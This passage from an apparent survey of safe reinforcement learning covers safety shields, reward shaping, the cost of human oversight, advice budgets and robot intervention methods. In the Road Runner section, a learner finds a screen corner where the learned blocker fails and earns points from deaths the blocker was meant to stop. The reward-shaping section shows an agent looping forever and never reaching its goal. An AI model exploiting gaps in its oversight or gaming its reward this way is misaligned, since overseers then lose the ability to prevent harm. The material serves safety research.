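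The argument requires the learner to have access to the shield's state. Suppose the tank's learner observes only the water level. At 50 litres, the action "close" sometimes closes the valve and sometimes does nothing, depending on how long the valve has been open. The learner cannot distinguish these cases, so the problem is no longer Markov when the water level is its only input. Adding the number of seconds since the valve last switched fixes this. The learner needs no extra input if the rules concern only the present state and the present observation determines the state of the abstraction.

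When every action the learner submits is unsafe, a shield placed after the learner must also draw the replacement from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time, though it may depend on the state and the submitted actions. Editing the rules halfway through training changes the problem the learner is solving.

The argument helps less with neural networks, since many deep-learning methods have no convergence proof to carry over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) claims that its shield keeps convergence guarantees in deep reinforcement learning, while shields that reject actions lose them. The shield computes a safer policy from the learner's policy and noisy sensor readings. This computation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network through the shield.

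### When no action is entirely safe

The tank's shield blocks any action that could possibly lead to a breach, however unlikely. On a road with other drivers, such a shield might block nearly everything. A *probabilistic shield* tolerates some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give each action a the value

risk(a) = the lowest achievable probability of a breach after taking a

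which assumes the safest possible choices from then on. The shield allows a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, and if the safest action carries a 20% risk, the limit is 40%. If the safest action carries no risk at all, the shield blocks every action that does, whatever the value of δ above zero.

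A fixed risk limit, such as 5% in every state, is easier to explain to a safety officer than a limit relative to the safest action. But if every action in a state carries more than a 5% risk, a fixed limit blocks them all. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the two. Their shield applies a fixed 5% limit unless that would block every action, in which case it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. This fallback can push the overall risk above 5%. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, the final policies broke the safety rule in about 8% of episodes.

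The program needs probabilities to calculate risks. Jansen and colleagues estimated them for the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They counted how often a ghost took each corridor, given roughly where Pac-Man was, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out the dots that Pac-Man collects for points, since dots don't affect whether a ghost catches him. This reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². Even so, the largest shield took about six hours to compute on a single processor.

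The designer must also decide how many steps ahead the shield checks. Over an unlimited future, the probability of an accident is often 1 whatever the learner does, and errors in the model build up, so Jansen and colleagues limited their shield to ten steps. In Pac-Man with one ghost, the shielded player won 84% of its training games and the unshielded player won 4%. With four ghosts, neither player won any games, although the shielded player scored more. Checking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

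Brorholt and colleagues built a test for this problem. The learner chooses between a safe road and a dangerous one with higher reward, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let the learner take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a breach. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no episodes did. In another test, where the learner collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 100 cut breaches from 47.1% to 4.0% of episodes but also cut the average reward from 24.6 to 8.3.

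Computing risks during the run avoids analysing states that the learner never reaches. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) did this for a two-player version of the game Snake, using the time a snake spends in one corridor to analyse the next junction. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it averaged more than ten seconds at close to 30 steps. That is too slow for Snake, but it might be fast enough for a factory vehicle that takes minutes to complete each task.

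### Small risks add up

All the thresholds so far apply to one decision at a time, but the person responsible for the system usually cares about the risk of the whole run. Heck and colleagues use a three-stage example to show how much the risk of one decision can differ from the risk of the whole run. At each of the first two stages, the learner can take or avoid a 10% risk of disaster. The third stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk.

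Suppose the whole run may carry at most a 20% risk. A learner that avoids both optional risks has a 10% risk, and one that takes a single optional risk has a 19% risk (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). At the first stage, a shield with δ = 0.5 compares 19% with 10% and allows the optional risk. The figures are the same at the second stage, so it allows that one too. A learner that takes both has a total risk of 27.1%, above the 20% limit. If there were ten optional risks instead of two, the same shield would allow all ten, and a learner that took them all would have a total risk of 69%.

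Keeping the risk below 20% requires memory of earlier choices, because the second gamble is acceptable only if the learner declined the first. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic* shield keeps a running total of the extra risk. Here that total can be at most 10 percentage points, the difference between the 20% limit and the unavoidable 10%. The first gamble adds 9 points. The second would bring the total to 17.1, so the shield blocks it.

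Memory does not solve the whole problem, though. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with one harmless action and one that is certain to cause a disaster. The limit on the risk of disaster over the whole run is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is not. If the robot proposes the disastrous action in the left room, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the robot would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe. The optimistic shield assumes the robot would have chosen the harmless action in the other room. It therefore allows the disastrous action in both, and the total risk is 100%.

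Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, in some environments no shield can both keep every learner within the limit and avoid interfering with every learner already within it. At a limit of exactly 0, the original kind of shield does both.

A designer who needs a guarantee on total risk therefore has to accept some unnecessary blocking. Heck and colleagues' *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the worst about the other room, is safe, but in their experiments it was about as restrictive as a shield that tolerates no risk. Their better alternative starts by allowing only the safest actions and then works through a log of the learner's attempted actions. It adds each logged action to the allowed set, computes the highest total risk that any learner could now run, and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. The order of the log matters, since allowing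 the disastrous action in one room rules it out in the other. The shield can also grow during training, but only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode breaks the guarantee.

In a power-management task with a limit of 5%, a reward-seeking agent without a shield reached a bad state in 47.9% of runs. A common step-by-step shield, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the safest action, blocked almost nothing and left the rate at 47.9%. The shield built from logs reduced the rate to 5.0% while allowing 84.8% of the agent's choices, compared with 77.1% for a shield that tolerates no risk. The step-by-step shield sometimes did better with cautious agents that hardly needed a shield. All the test environments were small, with at most about 87,000 states, and the method assumes that the designer knows every probability. A step-by-step threshold is a setting to tune and shouldn't be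 presented as a bound on the risk of an accident, a theoretical point that doesn't depend on the experiments.

### Turning rules into rewards

Subtracting points for breaking a rule is much easier than building a shield, but an agent can still come out ahead by risking a violation if the expected reward exceeds the expected penalty. In the Pac-Man experiments, the agent loses 500 points for being caught and earns 10 for eating a dot. A 1% chance of being caught means an average loss of 5 points, so if only these two amounts count, the best policy takes that chance for every dot.

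Penalties also have less effect the later they arrive. Brorholt and colleagues trained an unshielded learner with a strong penalty for breaches, and its final policies were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes on the two roads and 99.2% near the gravity well. They attributed this to positive rewards being more frequent. The discount factor of 0.9 probably contributed, because it reduces a 1,000-point penalty 75 steps away to less than half a point.

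Raising the penalty can also hurt performance. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grids, an unshielded learner with large penalties never reached the top score that the other learners reached. Jansen and colleagues also cite a result that rewards cannot, in general, express temporal-logic rules.

Rewards are better suited to hints. Even then, a bonus can teach the wrong behaviour, as a small loop shows. A robot stands one square from its goal, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. To encourage it, the designer pays 4 points for every step towards the goal. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 10 + 4 = 14. But the robot can also step back, which earns nothing, and then forward again for 4 points, and repeat this forever:

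0.9 × 4 + 0.9³ × 4 + 0.9⁵ × 4 + ⋯ = 3.6 / 0.19 ≈ 18.9

The best policy is now never to reach the goal.

The remedy is the bonus given earlier, F = γφ(s′) − φ(s), in which φ is called the *potential*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

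If φ is zero wherever an episode can end, the first term is zero when the episode ends. In an endless run, it shrinks towards zero. That leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the learner started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

For the robot, let φ be −4 times the distance to the goal. Finishing now earns a bonus of 0 − (−4) = 4, as before. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−8) + 4 = −3.2, and stepping forward again earns 0.9 × (−4) + 8 = 4.4. One loop is worth −3.2 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 0.76, and an endless series of loops is worth 0.76 / 0.19 = 4. The bonus adds 4 points whether the robot finishes or loops, so finishing is worth 14 and looping 4, the same 10-point difference as with no bonus.

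Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. But because a potential-based bonus never changes the best policy, it cannot enforce a rule. If the best policy under the original reward breaks the rule, it is still the best policy after shaping.

### What the guarantee covers

The original, zero-risk shield guarantees that no learner can break the specification, during training or afterwards, provided that the environment does only what the abstraction allows, the run starts in the winning region, and the shield stays on. The shield always leaves at least one action available. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action could lead to a breach whatever the learner did next.

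The shield guarantees only the properties in the specification. None of the four formulas for the tank covers temperature, so the shield would let the learner supply cold water.

Safety also depends on the accuracy of the abstraction. If a pressure surge brings in 3 litres a second, a valve opened at 93 litres can take the tank to 102. Overestimating the inflow is safe but makes the shield block harmless actions. If the inflow never exceeds 1 litre a second, opening the valve is safe up to 96 litres, but the shield still blocks it at 94, 95 and 96. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe, and when.

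In their construction, the program counts the game as won if the environment ever does something that the abstraction rules out, because the controller only has to succeed in environments that fit the abstraction. Every action is then a winning action, so a shield built exactly as described would stop blocking actions just when the abstraction has proved wrong. A real system should treat that event as an alarm and switch to a fixed safe behaviour.

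When the probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them during training. Brorholt and colleagues' shield starts from a map of which transitions are possible and calculates a range for each probability. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield can prevent the learner from ever collecting the data that would show an action is safe. The method therefore lets a random action bypass the shield 5% of the time, so it does not fully protect the learner during training. Each update to the shield also changes the problem the learner has to solve, and in three of the five test environments the reward dropped for a while after an update.

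Testing should look for both kinds of error. Replaying recorded runs through the abstraction will reveal any event that it wrongly rules out. Taking a policy that is known to work, running it with the shield on, and counting how often the shield interferes will reveal rules that are too strict. For the car in the valley, a policy that rocks back and forth would expose "always accelerate towards the flag" as a bad rule within one attempt. Finally, the tester should force the learner to propose actions on either side of each limit and check how the shield responds. For example, it should allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres but block this at 94.

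## What human attention costs and how to ration it

A shield needs a specification, but some catastrophes are easier to recognize than to define. A person can prevent those by watching the learner and blocking dangerous actions. However, learners that use neural networks often need millions of steps, too many for a person to watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch only at the start, then trained a program on that person's decisions to take over.

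### Four and a half hours of oversight

The experiment used three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could follow every frame. The person saw the game and the learner's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the learner received a penalty in place of its reward. A program stored every frame and proposed action, with a label showing whether the person had blocked the action.

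After 4.5 hours, the researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to predict the labels. The blocker then replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed. Like a reward model, it saves human attention, but it blocks actions instead of scoring them.

The blocker scores each proposed action from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless action, so the threshold can start very low, which blocks many harmless actions, and rise until the learner can learn the game.

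Losing at an Atari game harms nobody, so Saunders and colleagues had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic:

- In *Pong*, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In *Space Invaders*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases the player's bird, losing a life on the first level.

A player can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the two researchers who watched needed no skill at the games. Many real accidents are harder to prevent. Even in ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

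Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still became good players. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to learners that had not been used to train it, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A single session of watching can therefore serve several learners, at least when the catastrophe is this simple.

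### How a learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it can earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The reward therefore encouraged the deaths that the blocker had to prevent.

An early version of the blocker stopped the learner's usual way of getting killed, and deaths stayed rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way, running along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed because this position looks different from the rest of the game. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner with no oversight.

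The learner tried actions at random and repeated those that earned points, so it was likely to find any gap in the blocker that led to extra points. Finding one didn't require any information about the blocker. A low error rate on data from the first few hours can therefore be misleading, because the learner later produces different situations and returns most often to those where the blocker's errors let it earn extra points.

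The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker. After retraining, the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Human labelling mistakes had caused much of the trouble, and checking the labels took far less time than collecting them. Anyone who copies this method should review the labels before the person stops watching.

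### Why a penalty was not enough

Saunders and colleagues compared the blocker with a penalty alone. A person again blocked every catastrophe at the start, but afterwards nothing blocked the learner's actions, and it lost points for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the learner could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. Such a large penalty was impossible in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm cut every reward to between −1 and 1. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games, but they seemed to settle at a low rate instead of stopping.

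In Pong, the learner kept forgetting the penalty. Once it learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, its new experience contained no catastrophes, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned about them. Eventually it tried a catastrophic action again and received another penalty. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%.

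To check this explanation, the researchers counted how often a learner that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe, with the blocker there to stop it. It made 0.012 attempts per episode, or about one every 83 episodes. When they switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003. Making the learner always take its most probable action brought the rate to zero with learning off, but raised it to 0.079 with learning on. Random exploration therefore can't be the main cause. The blocker avoids the problem because its training has ended, so no new experience can overwrite what it learned.

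### What the watching costs

The cost of oversight is the time a person spends on one observation, multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are harmless, but the blocker needs enough examples of catastrophes to recognize them. Let N be the number of catastrophic examples it needs, and let ρ be the number of observations the person must see for each one. The person then has to see ρ × N observations. With t as the time per observation, the total cost is

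C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, which matches the length of the session.

The learner in that session was a beginner and attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that careful, teaching a program to recognize a paddle near the bottom of the screen would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds of human time. That is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

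A safer learner makes oversight data slower to collect. A person had to watch the beginner for about two minutes to get each example of a catastrophe, and would have had to watch the careful learner for 22 hours. This is awkward because anyone worried about accidents would prefer to start with a careful learner.

Saunders and colleagues suggest using a learner that seeks out catastrophes early on. If one proposed action in ten were catastrophic, collecting the 120 examples of catastrophes would take only 16 minutes. But the person would have to block a catastrophe every eight seconds, and a single miss on a real machine would be an accident, so the suggestion makes most sense in a simulator.

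The formula also requires knowing N. In Pong, 120 examples were enough because every catastrophe looks much the same. In Road Runner, the agent can die in many more ways, and a similar amount of human oversight did not produce a reliable blocker.

For some tasks, the human time required depends on how long the learner takes to reach every kind of danger. Saunders and colleagues consider the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the catastrophe is that the agent walks off a ledge and dies. They estimate that a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

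At 0.8 seconds per frame, the pace of the Pong session, a person would need about two and a half years without a break to get through 100 million frames. At 0.1 seconds, the assumed limit of human speed, the job would take 116 days without a break, or 347 eight-hour days. A year of full-time work is therefore about right for the fastest possible person, but far too little at the Pong pace.

The number of frames is less certain. If the learner chooses an action only every fourth frame, as the one in Space Invaders did, the person has 25 million choices to check. At 0.8 seconds each, that would take 231 days without a break. The estimate also reflects how slowly the algorithms of 2017 explored, and an algorithm that explored faster would need less supervision.

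### Advice on a budget

A person who gives advice, as opposed to blocking catastrophes, can afford to miss some moments. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied how to choose the moments when a teacher may give advice only n times. Their teacher was a program that had already learned the task, and they compared four strategies:

- *Early advising* gives advice in the first n states.
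- *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
- *Mistake correcting* also requires the learner to announce its next action, and gives advice only if that action is wrong.
- *Predictive advising* works without announcements by guessing the learner's next action from its past behaviour.

The importance of a state s is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest estimates of long-run reward:

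I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor, where turning left is worth 1,500 points and turning right 1,490. The importance is 10, and advice would be wasted. Next to a ghost, one direction may be worth 1,500 and the other 400, so the importance is 1,100. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice only near the ghost. For the car in the valley, importance rises and falls as the car rocks back and forth.

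Torrey and Taylor found that the same amount of advice can have different effects depending on when the learner receives it. Predicting the learner's mistakes was hard. In the car task, the teacher guessed the learner's next action correctly at most about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing among the three actions.

A budget limits how often the teacher gives advice, but the teacher still has to watch every state until the budget runs out. A selective teacher uses up the budget more slowly, so it has to watch for longer. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared teaching strategies in Pac-Man. A teacher that corrected every mistake from the start used up its budget in 10 episodes, while one that corrected only important mistakes took 90 and had to check 72,382 states. The selective teacher's learner averaged 3,056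 points after 200 episodes, compared with 2,688 for the next best strategy.

Early advising has an added advantage when the teacher is a person, because it lets them leave soonest. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that it works very well with neural networks, especially when the advice budget is small. Following the teacher for many steps in a row takes the learner to important states that it would rarely reach alone.

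All these teachers were programs, but for *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (2021), Burn, Crabbe and Hwa recruited 49 college students to teach learners the game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Each student had 10 minutes and a budget of 5,000 actions. Because people are too slow to step in at the right moment, the students could pause the game, rewind it by up to 50 states and take control from there. Most used up their budget within the first 100 episodes, and the learners then continued alone.

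These learners eventually averaged a reward of 41.0, compared with 26.4 for learners without a teacher and 41.8 to 44.8 for those with computer teachers. With ten minutes of ordinary people's time, they did nearly as well as learners that had a fully trained program present throughout. The result may not carry over to physical robots, because the setup included a rewind button and nobody can rewind a physical robot.

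Learners that were doing worse at the end of the human session later overtook the others, averaging 42.2 compared with 39.3. Burn and colleagues suspect that these learners' teachers had encouraged more exploration. The averages come from 1,470 learners, but all of them continued from just 49 teaching sessions, so the difference may depend heavily on a few teachers. Still, a learner's score at the end of a session seems to be a poor measure of the teaching.

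### Teacher and learner choosing the moments together

A teacher can watch less if the learner decides when to ask for attention. In Amir and colleagues' main method, the learner asks when its own estimates suggest that a state is important. The teacher then looks at the state and gives advice only if the state is important according to the teacher's better estimates and the learner is about to make a mistake. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the learner no longer needs help.

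This division of labour suits the information each side has. A learner's early estimates are poor, so it flags many states that turn out not to matter. The teacher can dismiss these quickly, but will miss an important state that the learner never flags.

The learners did about as well as those with a teacher that watched constantly, and the teacher checked 64,711 states instead of 72,382, a saving of 11%. But the teaching period grew from 90 episodes to 140. (Amir and colleagues give the shorter period as 50 episodes in one place and 90 in another. They also put the difference between the two periods at 50 episodes, which fits 90.)

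The setting determines which of these numbers matters. Amir and colleagues contrast a driver in a semi-autonomous car with an expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot. The driver has to be in the car anyway, so the number of moments that require attention matters most. The expert gives up time for the whole teaching period, so a longer one can cancel out the benefit of fewer such moments.

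The teacher no longer has to watch between calls, but the learner called for the teacher in about half of all states, which is too often for a person to do anything else in between. At the 0.8 seconds per observation from the Pong experiment, checking 64,711 states would take 14.4 hours, compared with 16.1 hours for constant watching.

The saving was much larger when the learner had practised alone for 300 episodes instead of 100. Joint choice then saved 92,163 states and lengthened the teaching period by only 10 episodes. A teacher who watches constantly needs more time with a better learner, because important mistakes become rarer. The same effect raised ρ in Pong. Asking for attention is therefore most useful later in training, when errors are rare but still matter.

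### Calling for help when uncertain

The learner can also ask for help when it is uncertain. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) describes a simple rule for this: the learner asks a person what to do if all its actions have similar estimated values. The rule uses the same gap in values as importance advising, but the learner asks when the gap is small instead of large.

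A small gap between the estimates for two actions is ambiguous. If they are 5.0 and 5.1, the estimates may still be too unreliable to show which action is better, or they may be accurate and either action is fine. In Amir and colleagues' experiment, a learner that called the teacher in states with a small gap did worse than one that called at random, because it rarely called in important states. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better signal in tasks where few mistakes are permanent, such as mapping new territory.

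A better measure is how much the final result could vary. In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Singi, He and colleagues (2023) have the robot estimate the variance of its total reward from the current state. Suppose one route always earns 5 points, while another earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but the variance is 0 for the safe route and 25 for the risky one, so the robot should call for help on the risky route. The robot learns these variance estimates step by step, much as it learns its value estimates. In simple navigation tasks, it made good use of a limited number of calls to an expert. It needed no expert during training, so the method rations help for a trained robot and doesn't reduce the human effort of teaching one.

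In robot learning, the usual sign of uncertainty is disagreement about the next action. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) distinguishes *human-gated* methods, in which the person decides when to step in, from *robot-gated* methods, in which the robot decides. It describes ThriftyDAgger as a robot-gated method that asks for help when its proposed actions vary widely. With earlier robot-gated methods, someone must tune the method for each task or choose the intervention rate beforehand.

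How readily a learner should ask for help depends on how much an interruption burdens the person, which researchers sometimes call the "bother" cost. If a failure is as bad as ten interruptions, asking is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of failure by more than 10 percentage points.

A learner can also ask for help when it is stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) deals with robots that can get into situations they cannot leave, such as having knocked an object out of reach. The learner trains a classifier to recognize these situations, using labels from a person, and receives a penalty for entering them. When it gets stuck anyway, it requests an intervention, so nobody has to monitor all of training. Labeling can take little effort because a robot that is stuck stays stuck. In a recording of 1,000 steps, a person can find the moment it got stuck with about ten yes-or-no answers, each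 of which halves the stretch left to search.

With all these methods, a person can stop watching but has to remain available to help. That is fine when a learner's failure to ask for help would only waste time. When it could lead to a catastrophe, the learner's uncertainty is a weak safeguard, because a learner can be confident and wrong. The learner that waited for the coyote in the corner had good reason to expect more points, so it might never have asked for help.

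Saunders and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition for any program that decides when a person should watch. For every new kind of catastrophe, the program must either block the action or make sure a person is overseeing it. They also describe a version that needs nobody on call, in which the program blocks every action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and sends it to a person to judge later. This would free the person almost completely, but only if the program reliably detects unfamiliar situations and waiting is safe, as it usually is for a robot arm but not for a car on a motorway.

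### Automatic interventions on physical robots

Much of the recent work on saving human attention concerns robot arms, where the standard baseline is HIL-SERL, in which a person makes all the corrections.

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a program to make most of them instead. It estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1 and expects a gain of at least ε per step. From the recent changes in V, it calculates a risk score:

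risk = (1 − V) × [(ε − latest change) + γ(ε − change before that) + ⋯]

Suppose V is 0.3, ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.9, and the last three changes, newest first, were 0, −0.01 and 0. The score is 0.7 × (0.02 + 0.027 + 0.0162), or about 0.044. A robot that gained 0.02 at each step would score 0. A brief drop while the robot adjusts its grip barely affects the score, but a long stall raises it. When the score is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation and steers the robot towards the good position that followed.

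Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that stalled progress preceded human takeovers, and they used this pattern to build a simulated person. It intervenes with one probability if the estimated value has risen by less than a set amount over the last few steps, and with another probability otherwise. They ranked six training methods by final success, and the ranking was the same with the simulated person as with real people. Simulated people that reacted to bad actions or intervened at random matched the real ranking less well. Developers could therefore compare methods in simulation before taking up people's time, although tuning this simulated person required recordings of real people.

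In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make the robot learn more from each correction without changing the person's role. Their program estimates how much each stored step would change the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its actions are. Steps that would narrow the policy abruptly can make the robot settle on a poor solution too early, while steps with almost no effect slow learning. At each policy update, the program therefore ignores the 5% of steps with the smallest effect and the 10% with the largest.

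Most of the steps ignored in training came from human interventions. On average, a human-controlled step affected entropy about fifty times as much as a robot-controlled one, so corrections were powerful but risky to learn from. Ignoring the same number of steps at random did not give the same benefit. Some of the work people put into corrections apparently does not help the robot and may even hold it back.

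In *UniIntervene++*, the successor to UniIntervene, Lin, Deng and colleagues let a program choose between three controllers while the robot trains: the learner's current policy, a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program built from routines for moving and gripping. The choosing program receives a small penalty for using either of the last two. It also regularly leaves the learner unassisted for a while, because otherwise it could not measure how much the learner had improved.

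All three methods reduced the share of steps under human control:

| Experiment | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniIntervene*, five tasks | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| *E2HiL*, six of its ten tasks | HIL-SERL | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| | HIL-SERL with E2HiL | 84.2% | 50.0% |
| *UniIntervene++*, five tasks | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
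| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The papers' headline figures are not comparable. UniIntervene reports 57% fewer human interventions, a relative change from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%, and an 8.6% gain in success, which is also relative (from 81% to 88%). E2HiL reports 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions over ten tasks. On the six tasks in the table, its reported 9.4% reduction in interventions is in percentage points. That is a relative reduction of 16%, still much smaller than UniIntervene's.

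The evidence that UniIntervene reduces human intervention is stronger than the evidence that it improves success rates. It needed less human control than HIL-SERL on all five tasks, but the difference between 81 and 88 successes could easily be chance, since each method had only 100 test attempts in total. UniIntervene++'s six-point lead is harder to attribute to chance because that comparison used 300 attempts per method.

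Intervention rates also depend on the operator. The two UniIntervene papers used the same type of arm and shared three tasks, yet HIL-SERL's rate was higher in the later paper on all three. On wiping a whiteboard, it rose from 30.5% to 63.1%, while UniIntervene's rate was 10.9% in both papers, possibly because the later paper reused the figure. An operator who knows which method is running may also unintentionally intervene earlier or later than they otherwise would, so a fair comparison would hide the method from the operator.

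### Hands-on time and watching time

All three projects measured the share of robot steps under human control. This captures the time a person spends acting, but not the effort of switching or the time spent watching between interventions.

UniIntervene++ also reports training times, which show how large the difference can be. The longest task, moving a ring, took 131 minutes, with 0.30% of steps under human control. If every step takes equally long, the person steered the robot for about 24 seconds. The shortest task, plugging in a USB connector, took 29 minutes and needed about 17 seconds of steering. If somebody had to stand by throughout in case of an unsafe movement, the two tasks took 131 and 29 minutes of that person's time.

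Lin, Deng and colleagues criticize existing systems for needing a skilled operator to monitor training continuously, but they still rely on a person to take over when the robot becomes unsafe. Most takeovers happened early, when the policy was still poor enough to reach unsafe states. A person might therefore leave after the early phase, or watch several robot arms at once. Their experiments, all on a single arm, did not test either possibility.

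The robot also didn't need less help overall. People or programs controlled it for 56% of training steps, and almost all of that help was automatic. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers removed the task-specific program. The intervention rate doesn't include the human work of preparing such a program or of providing the earlier interventions in UniIntervene's memory. E2HiL saves the least attention of the three, since a person still controlled half the steps and had to watch the rest to know when to take over.

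## The same advice given case by case and as rules

Most advice applies to more than one moment. An advisor who tells the hill-climbing car to accelerate right while it rolls right would say the same a few steps later and again in the next attempt. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested two ways to avoid this repetition. The learner can store each recommendation and reuse it when it returns to the same state, or the advisor can give a rule that covers many states.

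This study comes closest to directly comparing case-by-case advice with rules, because simulated advisors gave the same knowledge in both forms. However, they gave both forms during training, and the learner started every run with no rules, so the study provides only indirect evidence about rules written beforehand.

### A three-rule tree for the car

An advisor who adds rules one at a time will eventually write two that conflict. *Ripple-down rules* avoid this by making every new rule an exception to an earlier one. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, Paul Compton devised the method for updating large collections of rules, and it relies on experts' skill at spotting how cases differ.

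Each rule has a condition, a conclusion and a *cornerstone case*, which is the state that prompted the advisor to write it. For the car, the tree starts with a rule that always applies and gives no advice, so the learner explores as usual.

Suppose the car is at position −0.5, rolling right at a velocity of 0.01, and the learner is about to push left. The advisor objects but has no earlier advice to compare this case with, so they write the first rule that comes to mind: if the flag is to the right, push right.

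A little later the car is at −0.6, rolling left at −0.02. The tree recommends pushing right, which would spoil the run-up. The advisor objects again, and this time the program shows the current state next to the cornerstone case. The positions are similar, but the car is now moving the other way. The advisor picks out that difference and writes: if the car is rolling left, push left. The program attaches this as an exception to the rule it corrects:

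- Rule 1: always, give no advice.
  - Rule 2: except if the flag is to the right, push right. (Case: position −0.5, velocity 0.01)
    - Rule 3: except if the car is rolling left, push left. (Case: position −0.6, velocity −0.02)

To find the right advice, the program starts at the top rule and moves down to an exception whenever the exception's condition holds. It uses the advice from the last rule that holds. A car rolling left gets rule 3, and any other car gets rule 2. Following this advice is enough to rock the car out of the valley.

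The advisor started with "always accelerate towards the flag", a rule that fails on its own, and improved on it without having to rewrite rule 2 or think through the whole tree. The new rule also doesn't change the advice for the earlier cornerstone case, because the rule's condition has to distinguish the two cases. The advisor could still pick the wrong difference. "If the car is left of −0.55, push left" would also separate these two cases, but the advisor would have to add more exceptions later.

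Bignold and colleagues gave their best-informed advisor almost the same tree, which recommends right if the velocity is above zero and left otherwise.

### Following stored advice less and less

Stored advice can be wrong, and a learner that always follows it never finds out. Bignold and colleagues therefore used *probabilistic policy reuse*, a technique from Fernández and Veloso. The learner always takes an action that the advisor has only just recommended. Otherwise, if it has stored advice for the current state, it chooses as follows:

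- with probability ψ, follow the stored advice
- with probability 1 − ψ, use its own policy, including some random exploration

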